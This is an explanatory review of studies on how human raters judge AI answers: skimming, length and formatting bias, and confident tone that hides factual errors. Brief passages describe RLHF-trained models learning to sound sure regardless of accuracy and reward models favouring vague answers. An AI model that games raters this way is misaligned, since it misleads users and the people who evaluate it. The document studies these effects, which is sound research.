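| 140 words | 21.9 seconds | 45.4 seconds |

The longest passages were nearly six times as long as the shortest, but people reading on screen took only about one and a half times as long to judge them. Listeners, who could not speed up the recording or skip ahead, took 2.6 times as long. Both groups did the same task with the same passages, so the difference is probably largely due to readers skipping text. Even the listeners answered the longest passages when, on average, about two thirds of the recording had played.

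The readers who skipped showed no visible loss of accuracy. They judged 68% of passages correctly and the listeners 66%, a difference so small that the researchers treated the groups as equivalent. Among the on-screen readers, accuracy also did not steadily decline with length. It was 67% for the shortest passages and 74% for the longest.

### Time grows more slowly than length

Each judgment has a fixed cost, such as reading the query and clicking an answer, and that alone would make time rise more slowly than length. A straight line separates the fixed cost from the pace at which people get through extra words:

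$$T = a + \frac{W}{v}$$

Here $a$ is the fixed cost, $W$ the number of words and $v$ the pace. Drawing the line through the shortest and longest documents in each set of data gives these values:

| Task | Fixed cost $a$ | Pace for extra words $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, 100 to 1,000 words (Smucker and colleagues) | 8 seconds | 3,600 words a minute |
| Passages on screen, 25 to 140 words (Roy and colleagues) | 12 seconds | 890 words a minute |
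| Passages with audio, 25 to 140 words (Roy and colleagues) | 11 seconds | 250 words a minute |

The time people spend regardless of length is similar in each case, but their pace through extra words differs. When people cannot skip, they go through extra words at about the ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute. When they can skip, they go nearly four times as fast in short passages and fifteen times as fast in long documents, or about 3,600 words a minute. These estimates are rough because each uses only two data points, but no plausible error would bring 3,600 words a minute down to reading speed.

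These paces can't be applied directly to pairs of AI answers. A single sentence can settle whether a document is relevant, so a judge who finds it can stop reading there, but a rater who skims an AI answer may miss a false claim. The MultiPref raters had a task closer to the grapefruit pair. Their time rose with length, but the correlation of 0.47 doesn't measure how steeply. The story readers all worked at one length, so their times don't show this either.

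The time people take also depends on the topic and the judge. Roy and colleagues cite one study in which judges went through documents faster when the topic was easy, and another in which judges who enjoy demanding mental work took longer and agreed more often with experts. The second result could mean that extra time improves judgments, or equally that careful people are both slower and better at judging.

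Raters spend less time per word on longer texts, and there are two possible explanations. A rater who gets the same time for every text may run out, as the GlobalLogic rater with her 15-minute timer may have done. Or a rater may choose to skim with plenty of time left, as the lawyers may have done and as Roy and colleagues' on-screen judges apparently did with no time limit. A longer limit would help only raters who run out of time.

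## Length, formatting and the look of thoroughness

A rater who skims two long answers still notices their length and layout, and forms an impression of how much each one covers, called *apparent thoroughness*. Choosing the answer that looks more thorough can be reasonable, because a longer answer may contain something the reader needs. But a preference for length is a bias if the rater would keep it even when the extra words added nothing useful.

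### Three edits to the grapefruit answer

Imagine three edited versions of the plain, correct grapefruit answer.

In one version, an editor adds 40 words telling people on simvastatin to call their doctor if they get unexplained muscle pain. This version is longer and better, and a rater is right to prefer it.

In another version, the editor adds 150 words that restate the question, define cholesterol and repeat the advice at the end. Readers learn nothing they wanted to know and spend about 40 seconds longer reading. A rater who prefers this version is probably reacting to its length.

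In the last version, the editor keeps every sentence but turns the paragraphs into bullets and puts the drug names in bold. The content is the same, so a preference for this version can only come from the layout. That preference may still be reasonable, because someone who takes pravastatin will find their drug faster. But if the editor also trims the sentences to fit the bullets and drops the explanation of the gut enzyme, the content is no longer the same.

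If the rater prefers the edited version each time, all three labels are identical and don't show whether the rater valued the warning or just the extra words. Researchers need an experiment to find out. They can hold the content fixed and change only the cue, as with the bullets. This is harder to do with length, because adding words always changes the text. Instead, they can use *length inversion*, in which they take a pair where the better answer is also the longer one and regenerate the weaker answer to make it the longer one. Raters who judge only the content should then make the same choices as before, provided the regenerated answer is no better than the old one.

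### Lawyers and the longer document

Yang and colleagues used length inversion in their study of 51 lawyers. The 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview or rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour, came from a private collection built by Harvey, a legal AI company. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, write documents for each task at three levels of quality by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

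For each task, a lawyer either compared the three documents in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a checklist of points that experts had written for that task. The researchers collected 1,530 choices between pairs and 1,539 rubric scores.

In this study, a "better" document is one the model wrote under a more demanding instruction. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic, and another AI model, GPT-5.4, preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons. Nobody checked each document to confirm that it was better than its counterpart.

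The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the better document was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time. They clearly weren't just picking the longer one, or they would have been right 99.3% of the time.

The lawyers also can't have read everything. They took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents, less than half the 4.73 minutes they took to score one against a rubric. The length gaps and ratios in the data imply documents of very roughly 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words, and reading all three once at an ordinary speed would take about 18 minutes. Three comparisons at the median pace take less than six. Each document appears in two of the three pairs, but even if the lawyers never reread one, they had time for only about a third of the text.

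### Did the longer documents contain more?

The rubric scores give some idea of whether the extra words were useful. Yang and colleagues compared the points that excellent and intermediate documents earned on the same checklist item. The two tied 75.4% of the time, while the excellent document earned more points 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5%. Overall, the better document scored higher on the rubric in only 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

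So documents twice as long did only slightly better on points that experts had thought worth listing. The extra text may have added little of value, or the checklists may have missed what made the longer documents better, such as subtle reasoning or good judgment, which are hard to list in advance. In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 67 of 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the instructions, and most of those 67 concerned completeness. This weakens the argument that the checklists measured the wrong things, although a checklist with a few items on completeness can still be too coarse to show the difference.

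GPT-5.4 scored the documents against the same rubrics, and its scores suggest that writing more has a downside. It awarded the excellent documents, which were the longest, an average of 10.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the intermediate ones. But it also deducted more from them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material, 3.0 points against 1.9, so they ended up slightly behind, at 7.3 points against 7.5. The lawyers' scores don't show this pattern clearly, since removing deductions made little difference to how well those scores separated the levels.

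### Reversing which document is longer

For the length inversion, 12 of the lawyers returned and judged 300 pairs that they had judged before. The excellent document stayed the same. The researchers regenerated the weaker one, using the same instruction about quality but a new target length:

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

Here $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent document and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, the weaker one's new target would be 2,200. The gap would still be 700 words, but the weaker document would now be longer.

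| Pair | Judgments | Chose the excellent document at first | Chose it after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the change, the lawyers preferred the document written to a lower standard more often than not. Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original preference came with length by assuming that reversing the lengths turns an advantage into an equal disadvantage and changes nothing else:

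$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the part of the preference associated with length and $Q$ is the rest. Solving the two equations gives $L = 13.3$ percentage points and $Q = 7.0$, so length is associated with about 66% of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were the same length.

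With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise. Length probably mattered a good deal, but the 95% confidence interval for its share of the advantage runs from about 44% to 94%.

The assumption that nothing else changed is also doubtful. A model that writes 2,200 words instead of 800 may well include analysis it left out the first time. Suppose the regenerated documents were better, and the excellent documents lost 10 points in the second round for that reason alone. The calculation would then have counted half of that, 5 points, as an effect of length. The true $L$ would be 8.3 points, or 41% of the original advantage. If the model instead padded the documents and made them worse, the calculation would underestimate the effect of length.

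For this reason, and because thorough legal work may need more words, Yang and colleagues caution against treating the 66% as a measure of bias. Their experiment changed length and possibly quality together, so it can't show how much of the preference was a mistake.

The size of the length gap mattered little in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (962 to 3,171 words). The rate was slightly higher in between. Lawyers who use length as a cue may notice only which document is longer, not by how much. But a larger gap should also have come with a larger difference in quality, so the flat rate is puzzling if the lawyers were judging quality too.

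### Slower choices and more experienced lawyers

An appendix reports that lawyers chose the better document 70.8% of the time in the slower half of evaluations, compared with 64.9% in the faster half. The better document was almost always the longer one, so the slower choices also favoured length more often. Lawyers who took more time may have judged better because they found real strengths in the longer document, or they may have been impressed by seeing more of it.

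The results by experience are ambiguous in the same way. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years in practice chose the better document 74.3% of the time, while those with 20 years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. Senior lawyers could be worse at spotting quality in these documents, or less willing to reward length. Analyzing the inverted pairs by time and experience could help separate these explanations, but 300 judgments from 12 people are too few to divide much further.

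### Clinicians preferred longer answers

A preference for longer answers would do little harm in medicine if longer answers were also better. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians on MOOVE, a platform for testing AI models on clinical questions. Clinicians saw two answers without knowing which models wrote them, chose the better one, and rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. A rating of −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure, such as misleading or unsafe advice.

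The answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected, but longer answers failed more often. Long answers failed 49.7% of harmlessness ratings, compared with 22.6% for short ones, and 49.6% of accuracy ratings, compared with 24.1%.

The figures don't establish that clinicians chose the more dangerous answer because it was longer. The preference for length comes from comparing two answers to the same question, while the failure rates come from comparing answers across all questions. Difficult cases may need longer answers and also lead to more mistakes. Failure rates were also higher for longer case descriptions, at 36.9% on harmlessness against 22.0% for shorter ones.

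Longer answers may also fail more often simply because they contain more claims. If each claim has the same small chance of making an answer harmful, an answer with $k$ times as many claims fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

where $f$ is the failure rate of the shorter answer. With $f$ at 22.6%, an answer with twice as many claims would fail 40% of the time, and one with 2.7 times as many would reach the observed 49.7%. Real errors aren't independent in this way, but the calculation shows how a model that is equally careful throughout can produce riskier answers just by writing more.

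In about 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians chose the answer to which they gave the lower harmlessness score only 4.0% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues give more weight to the 46.0% of votes in which the chosen answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, though, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on some other basis. The same clinicians also made both the ratings and the choices, so someone who liked an answer because it looked thorough may have rated it as safer for the same reason.

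Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.62), but among long answers there was almost no relationship (0.01). Clinicians may find it easier to judge accuracy in a short answer, which would fit the earlier estimates of checking time. The correlations are only suggestive, because the comparison covered just 13 models and they were not all tested on the same cases.

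Elhassan and colleagues also found that accuracy and harmlessness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly less well than the combination of length, clarity and completeness, which they call the surface signal. That name is misleading because clinicians rated clarity and completeness after looking at the answer, and a complete answer is often a better one. We therefore can't tell from this result how much length mattered by itself.

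### Reading and listening to the same words

People can see how long a written answer is before they read it, but they can't do this with a recording, so comparing the two is a way to test the effect of seeing the length without changing the content. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts with two AI answers each and had software read the answers aloud. Of the 94 participants who passed an attention check, about half read the answers and the others listened to them, with no way to skip ahead on the first playback. Everyone rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider.

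Longer answers received higher ratings from both readers and listeners. The same increase in length went with 4.92 extra points for readers and 3.52 for listeners, a gap of about 40%. This difference only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.045$), and a new study could easily find a smaller difference.

Useful information in a longer answer should help its rating whether people read or hear it. This suggests that some of the extra 1.4 points for readers came from seeing that the answer was long. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners are less able to use length as a shortcut because they can't skim or judge an answer's size at a glance. But listeners may also find long recordings tedious and mark them down for it, in which case the readers' ratings would be fairer. The experiment measures the gap between the two groups but doesn't show which group's ratings are closer to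 the right answer.

Listening didn't remove the preference for length, either. It remained at 3.52 points, which could reflect useful content, an impression of thoroughness from sound alone, or both. In a smaller follow-up where participants also heard the earlier part of the conversation instead of reading it, the effect of length was close to zero.

### What people say they want and what they reward

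The prompts in the listening experiment came from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 of people's chats with AI models and their ratings of the answers. Participants first said how much they cared about various qualities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared those statements with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants gave to 29,347 answers. Up to four models answered each prompt, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt.

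Participants said they cared most that answers were helpful and relevant (89.6 out of 100 on average) and factual and informative (88.7). The survey didn't ask about length, but length had the strongest association with ratings of any text feature the researchers measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for the model that wrote it and other features of the text. The corresponding figure for relevance to the prompt, as measured by a computer program, was 3.69 points.

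This doesn't mean that people cared more about length than about relevance. Software can count words easily but can measure relevance only crudely, and a crude measure of a quality will have a weak association with ratings even if people value that quality a great deal. Some of the quality's effect may then be attributed to length, because relevant and informative answers are often longer.

Participants also rated longer answers as more "factual and informative". A longer answer can be more informative without being more likely to be true, but the survey combined both qualities in one item, so the ratings don't distinguish participants who thought longer answers told them more from those who thought they were more accurate.

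The median answer in PRISM had 57 words, which takes about 14 seconds to read. Raters could easily read every answer in full, so lack of time doesn't explain why they favoured longer ones. Extra words are also more likely to help at this length, since a 57-word answer often leaves out something useful. The preference may not carry over to the 500-word grapefruit answers, which have more room for padding.

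Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and found that 24% had explicitly asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. The search missed most indirect requests, so the true percentages are probably higher. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings. Participants who asked for longer or shorter answers could describe what they wanted, so their preference looks more like a taste than an unnoticed bias.

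### A dataset where length barely differs

Broukhim and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on the effect of length on reward models. *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, by Shen, Zheng and colleagues, proposes a way to reduce length bias in training, and *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, investigates the correlation between length and reward.

In some preference datasets, chosen and rejected answers differ little in length. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers were on average only 16 characters (2.87 words) longer, and in most pairs the two answers had nearly the same length.

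| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 956 characters | 940 characters |
| Median length | 739 characters | 716 characters |

These averages may include the earlier turns of each conversation as well as the final answer. If so, the answers are shorter than the averages in the table, and the 16-character gap is a larger share of their length, but it is small either way.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from lawyers and PRISM participants, because raters can't show much preference for length when the two answers are about equally long. In the lawyers' study, the documents often differed in length by several hundred words. To learn whether the HH-RLHF raters favoured longer answers, one would need to count how often the longer answer won in pairs with a large gap.

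Opposite preferences can also cancel out in an average. The HH-RLHF raters judged both helpfulness and harmlessness. In half the conversations, they might have preferred an answer 30 words longer than the alternative because it was more helpful, and in the other half, one 24 words shorter because it briefly refused a harmful request. The preferred answers would then be only 3 words longer on average, even though the two answers differed by at least 24 words in every pair.

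There is some indirect evidence for this. Oprea and Bâra added the length of each answer as a separate input to a reward model and measured how well the model told chosen answers from rejected ones. The score rose from 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chosen and rejected answers had almost the same average length, so length shouldn't help much by itself. The model may have learned that length counts in favour of an answer in some contexts and against it in others. Adding a toxicity score helped more, raising the result to 0.80.

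### Headings, lists and bold text

Researchers can change an answer's formatting, unlike its length, without changing its words, so the effect of formatting is easy to test. A program can add or remove headings, bullets, bold text and emoji in seconds. Researchers then show some raters a plain version of an answer and others a formatted one, each next to the same rival answer, and compare how often the two versions win. If the formatted version wins 60% of the time and the plain one 50%, the 10-point difference comes from the formatting.

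The PRISM results separate formatting from length statistically, though not through a controlled test of this kind. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, answers with one standard deviation more lists and headings received 1.93 more rating points than others of the same length, about a third of the 5.56 points for length. Participants also perceived answers with more lists and headings as more helpful and more creative. The measure adds up list items, headings and lines with bold text, so it doesn't show which of these people liked, and it leaves out emoji.

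Lists and headings could earn these points in two ways. They can make an answer easier to use, even for a reader who checks every claim, and they can make an answer look organised and complete when it isn't. A rater who sees five bold headings may assume that the writer considered five aspects of the question, although some of the sections may contain almost nothing. The table in the polished grapefruit answer lets readers find their drug quickly, but it also makes the wrong entry for simvastatin look like something the writer looked up.

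The lawyers' documents all followed the same formatting rules, including numbered sections, short headings and a summary or conclusion. This kept the style roughly constant across the three levels, which may explain why formatting seems to have had little influence on the lawyers' choices. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each choice from word count, readability and the numbers of headings and list items. Their prediction scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Knowing only which document was longer gives about the same score, so the headings and lists added very little.

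Comparison sites such as compar:IA, whose voters can see any formatting a model produces, can adjust their rankings for this. They add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \beta\,\Delta F\big)$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two AI systems, $\Delta F$ is how much more formatting $A$'s answer has than $B$'s, and $\beta$ is how much voters reward formatting. The site estimates all of these from the votes. Suppose system $A$ wins 60% of its votes against $B$, which means a lead of about 0.41. If heavier formatting accounts for 0.20 of that lead, the adjusted lead is 0.21, and $A$ should win about 55% of votes between equally formatted answers. The same method works for length.

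This adjustment has the same weakness as the estimates of length bias. If a system uses tables where tables help, subtracting the effect of formatting takes away credit it deserves. The method also needs votes in which formatting and quality don't always go together. In the lawyers' original data, the better document was longer 99.3% of the time, so no statistical adjustment could have separated length from quality. Yang and colleagues had to generate new documents to do it.

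## Confident tone and missed factual errors

The two grapefruit answers also differ in tone, and the polished one sounds sure even where it is wrong, about simvastatin. *Assertiveness* is how confident an answer's wording is, whether or not the answer is correct. Assertiveness can do more harm than length if it makes raters notice fewer mistakes.

### What makes an answer sound sure

A few words can make an answer sound more or less certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, sort such phrases into strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", and weakeners, or hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". A sentence with neither, like "It's Nouakchott", is a plain statement.

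Assertiveness is easy to confuse with correctness and calibration. "Simvastatin is definitely safe with grapefruit juice" and "Simvastatin is probably safe with grapefruit juice" are equally wrong, but the first is more assertive. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many statements. A calibrated model is right nearly every time it says "certainly" and about half the time it says "maybe". Readers can't judge calibration from one answer without knowing whether the answer is true. The annotation prompt in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) asks whether a text's confidence fits its correctness, so whoever answers it has to check the facts first.

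Assertiveness is distinct from fluency and complexity. Fluency is about grammar and flow, and a fluent answer can be full of hedges. Complexity is about vocabulary and sentence structure. "Grapefruit juice inhibits intestinal CYP3A4" is more complex than "Grapefruit juice blocks a gut enzyme", but no more assertive. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which deals with AI models that grade answers, also lists a bias towards assertive answers separately from biases towards length, attractive formatting and specific detail.

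### Which errors lower a score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined which faults lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. Four AI models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were human-written texts from the source datasets. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rated the answers, seeing two for the same request at a time.

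One group marked each answer yes or no for ten types of error. These were harmful content, poor grammar, acting like a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request and self-contradiction. A different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then predicted each answer's overall score $q_i$ from its errors:

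$$q_i \approx b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\, e_{ik}$$

Here $e_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ has error $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the score of an answer with no errors, and $w_k$ is how much error $k$ lowers the score. They fitted the weights with the lasso, which sets a weight to zero unless it clearly improves the prediction.

Six of the ten error types received a weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The four types with no weight each appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, too few to say whether raters cared about them. Rarity doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors, because raters marked them in 4% to 8% of each source's answers and marked refusals in no more than about 3%.

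It makes sense that refusals lower overall scores a lot, since they leave the user with nothing. It is harder to tell why factual errors have only a small effect. The raters who gave overall scores may have seen the mistakes and not minded, or they may never have noticed them. Hosking and colleagues asked only the other group of raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

That group also found factual errors hard to judge. When several raters marked the same answers, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the raters were accurate, because they could all miss the same mistake.

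### An overall impression spreads to the details

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some pairs in which one answer came from the same model but responded to a different request. For example, the answer to a request for a sloe gin recipe might be a good guide to cleaning a carpet. Raters gave the mismatched answer the lower overall score more than 97% of the time.

A mismatched answer should be marked down for relevance, but moving it doesn't make its statements less true or more contradictory. Raters marked mismatched answers for repetition, refusal and formatting about as often as usual, but more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences their judgment of each part.

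The factual marks may have a more innocent explanation. A rater who sees a summary of one article next to the text of another may reasonably call the summary false, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. This doesn't explain the marks for self-contradiction, which a rater can judge from the answer alone.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found something similar with 800 online participants. Each participant saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and was asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the dataset's label, and 27% did if it went against the label. Many participants seem to have disliked the conclusion and then found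 fault with the reasoning. Some of them may have been right, though, since an argument for a bad moral verdict can have a weak step that the researchers' checkers accepted.

Asking raters to mark specific errors might also change their overall scores. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the group that marked errors gave overall scores that followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's scores did. The researchers conclude that looking for specific errors primed raters to care about them. But the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so anyone with a low opinion of an answer could have marked more errors and given it a lower score. A fairer test would compare their overall scores with errors marked by other people.

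### Telling the same models to sound sure

In a follow-up experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. One was to be cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew it very well. Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. This produced 1,500 answers. Answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model, replaced the human-written texts.

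Separate groups of crowdworkers gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. None of them saw the hidden instructions. Because changing a model's tone might also affect how many mistakes it makes, the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left refusals out of the comparison.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
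|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simpler language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| More complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did under every instruction, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Crowdworkers found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the fewest in cautious answers and nearly the most in assertive ones. The complexity of the answers made little difference to how many errors the crowdworkers marked.

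The last column is not quite the chance that one rater notices an error. In the earlier experiment, each answer received four judgments and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half. If the researchers combined the marks in the same way here, and each rater notices an error independently with probability $p$ and never raises a false alarm, the group marks it with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

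If each rater has a 30% chance $p$ of catching an error, the group marks it only 22% of the time, about the baseline rate. The group's rates for cautious and assertive answers correspond to $p$ values of about 55% and 18%. Some raters may therefore have caught errors and been outvoted, but tone still makes a large difference.

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one, picks the correct answer whenever they notice the error, and otherwise picks at random. If the wrong answer is cautious and they notice the error 55% of the time, they choose correctly about 78% of the time. If the wrong answer is assertive and they notice the error 18% of the time, they choose correctly 59% of the time. If they also choose the assertive answer 60% of the time when they see no error, their accuracy falls to 51%.

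Crowdworkers also missed errors that weren't factual. The researchers found that 15.2% of baseline answers misrepresented the request, but crowdworkers marked this error in only 5.0%. In the assertive answers, the figures were 19.3% and 2.6%. Raters could have found these errors by comparing the answer with the request on their screen. They could also have spotted repetition without a search engine, but in assertive answers crowdworkers marked it 1.2% of the time, against the researchers' 10.5%. Raters would miss all three kinds of error if they skimmed, or if a good impression of the whole answer made them less critical.

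### Problems with the comparison

The researchers themselves acted as the experts, and they expected people to miss errors in assertive answers. If that expectation led them to look harder at confident answers, part of the gap would come from their own marking. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Hiding the instructions wouldn't have solved this, because the confident tone would still have been obvious from the answers.

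The sample they checked is also small. Their percentages imply 48 to 60 answers for each instruction, so each rate could easily be off by about 10 points either way. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was 5.4 points for cautious answers, 16.1 for baseline answers and 22.3 for assertive ones. The difference between cautious and assertive answers is larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference between baseline and assertive answers could easily be due to chance. The evidence that a cautious tone makes raters more alert is therefore stronger than the evidence that an extra-confident tone makes them less alert than usual.

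The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. The instruction to be cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers asked the model Command 52B for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious answer included a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead, so a rater who marked it down would be reacting to its content.

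Across the whole experiment, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Raters may score an answer higher because it sounds sure, but they may also find a good answer more convincing, and the researchers say they can't tell which comes first. The wording of the question makes this even harder to tell, because raters judged assertiveness under the heading "Persuasiveness", by how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was. A good answer ought to be persuasive, so some correlation with quality was almost guaranteed.

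Llama 2 was the only model in the experiment trained with RLHF. Its answers were more assertive than other models' answers with similar quality scores, which would be expected if training had rewarded an assertive tone along with quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways. Command 52B, which scored well with a less assertive tone, was made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

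### How long raters spent on each pair

Hosking and colleagues published instructions and pay rates that include no time limit. They didn't vary how much time raters had, so their study can't show that lack of time made raters miss errors or trust assertive answers.

Raters' pay gives a rough idea of how long they took. Those who marked errors earned £0.60 per pair, and the median rater earned more than £13 an hour, which works out to less than 2 minutes 46 seconds per pair. In that time, raters read the request, which could be a whole news article, and both answers. In the follow-up, they also made seven judgments about each answer, gave it an overall score, and were supposed to look up facts.

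A typical adult reads about 660 words in 2 minutes 46 seconds. Someone who only checked claims in that time would get through six to ten, at the 17 to 28 seconds per claim that Min and colleagues' fact-checkers needed. Few of these raters could have looked up much in that time, though they were free to take longer. Raters who gave only an overall score earned £0.30 a pair, which implies less than 83 seconds per pair.

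The raters' speed may explain why they missed so many errors overall, but it would explain why they missed more in assertive answers only if hurried raters rely more on tone. Testing that would take an experiment that varied both the time limit and the tone of the answers.

### What preference datasets reward

Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar bias in four datasets used to train a public reward model. They counted how often strengtheners and weakeners appeared in the answers raters chose and in those they rejected.

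| Wording | In chosen answers | In rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters rejected hedged answers slightly more often than they chose them, but the same was true of answers with strong certainty words ("strengtheners"). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with strengtheners, and chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to prefer strengtheners but found only a bias against hedging.

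This partly conflicts with Hosking and colleagues' correlation, but the two studies define confidence differently. Hosking and colleagues' raters judged the tone of a whole answer, and a plain statement can sound very sure. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to difficult trivia questions. The participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain". So readers already treat an answer without hedges as confident, and stronger words may add nothing or sound boastful.

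The reward model had a much stronger preference for plain wording over hedged wording. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies that consisted of phrases such as "I think it's". Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain reply would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, plain answers beat hedged ones only about 52% to 55% of the time, depending on how one reads the 9%. But the bare phrases are very different from the longer answers in the datasets, so the reward model may penalise a single "perhaps" in a 500-word answer less heavily.

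Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of the same models at different stages of training, which is a fairer test than comparing Llama 2 with models from other companies. The GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 base models used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF-trained versions did the reverse. A GPT-3 version trained on example answers but without RLHF was similar to the base models.

Raters with no time to check answers may have had good reason to prefer confident ones to hedged ones. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, against 32% of those that expressed uncertainty. At those rates, if exactly one of a confident answer and a hedged answer is correct, it will be the confident one about 71% of the time, assuming the two are independent.

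The rule that confident answers are more likely to be correct fails in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers found twice as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones. They told their models how confident to sound, unlike Zhou and colleagues, whose models chose their own level of confidence, which therefore carried some information about whether their answers were correct. Training that rewards a confident tone would also push models to sound sure regardless of accuracy, and a rater who sees only the finished answer can't tell why it sounds confident.

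*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges favoured vague answers more than human raters did. A vague answer can still sound confident. For example, "Grapefruit juice affects some medicines" contains no hedging, but it doesn't tell someone taking simvastatin whether the juice affects their drug.

### Changing only the wording

Park and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the content fixed and changing a few words in the moral reasoning their participants read. They inserted either hedges like "might" and "perhaps" or confident words like "definitely" and "obvious", and kept the length nearly the same. They also planted errors in three quarters of the texts by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

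| Tone | Reported an error | Agreed with the verdict (1–7) | Trusted the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system stayed about the same. A survey measuring only trust would have missed this effect.

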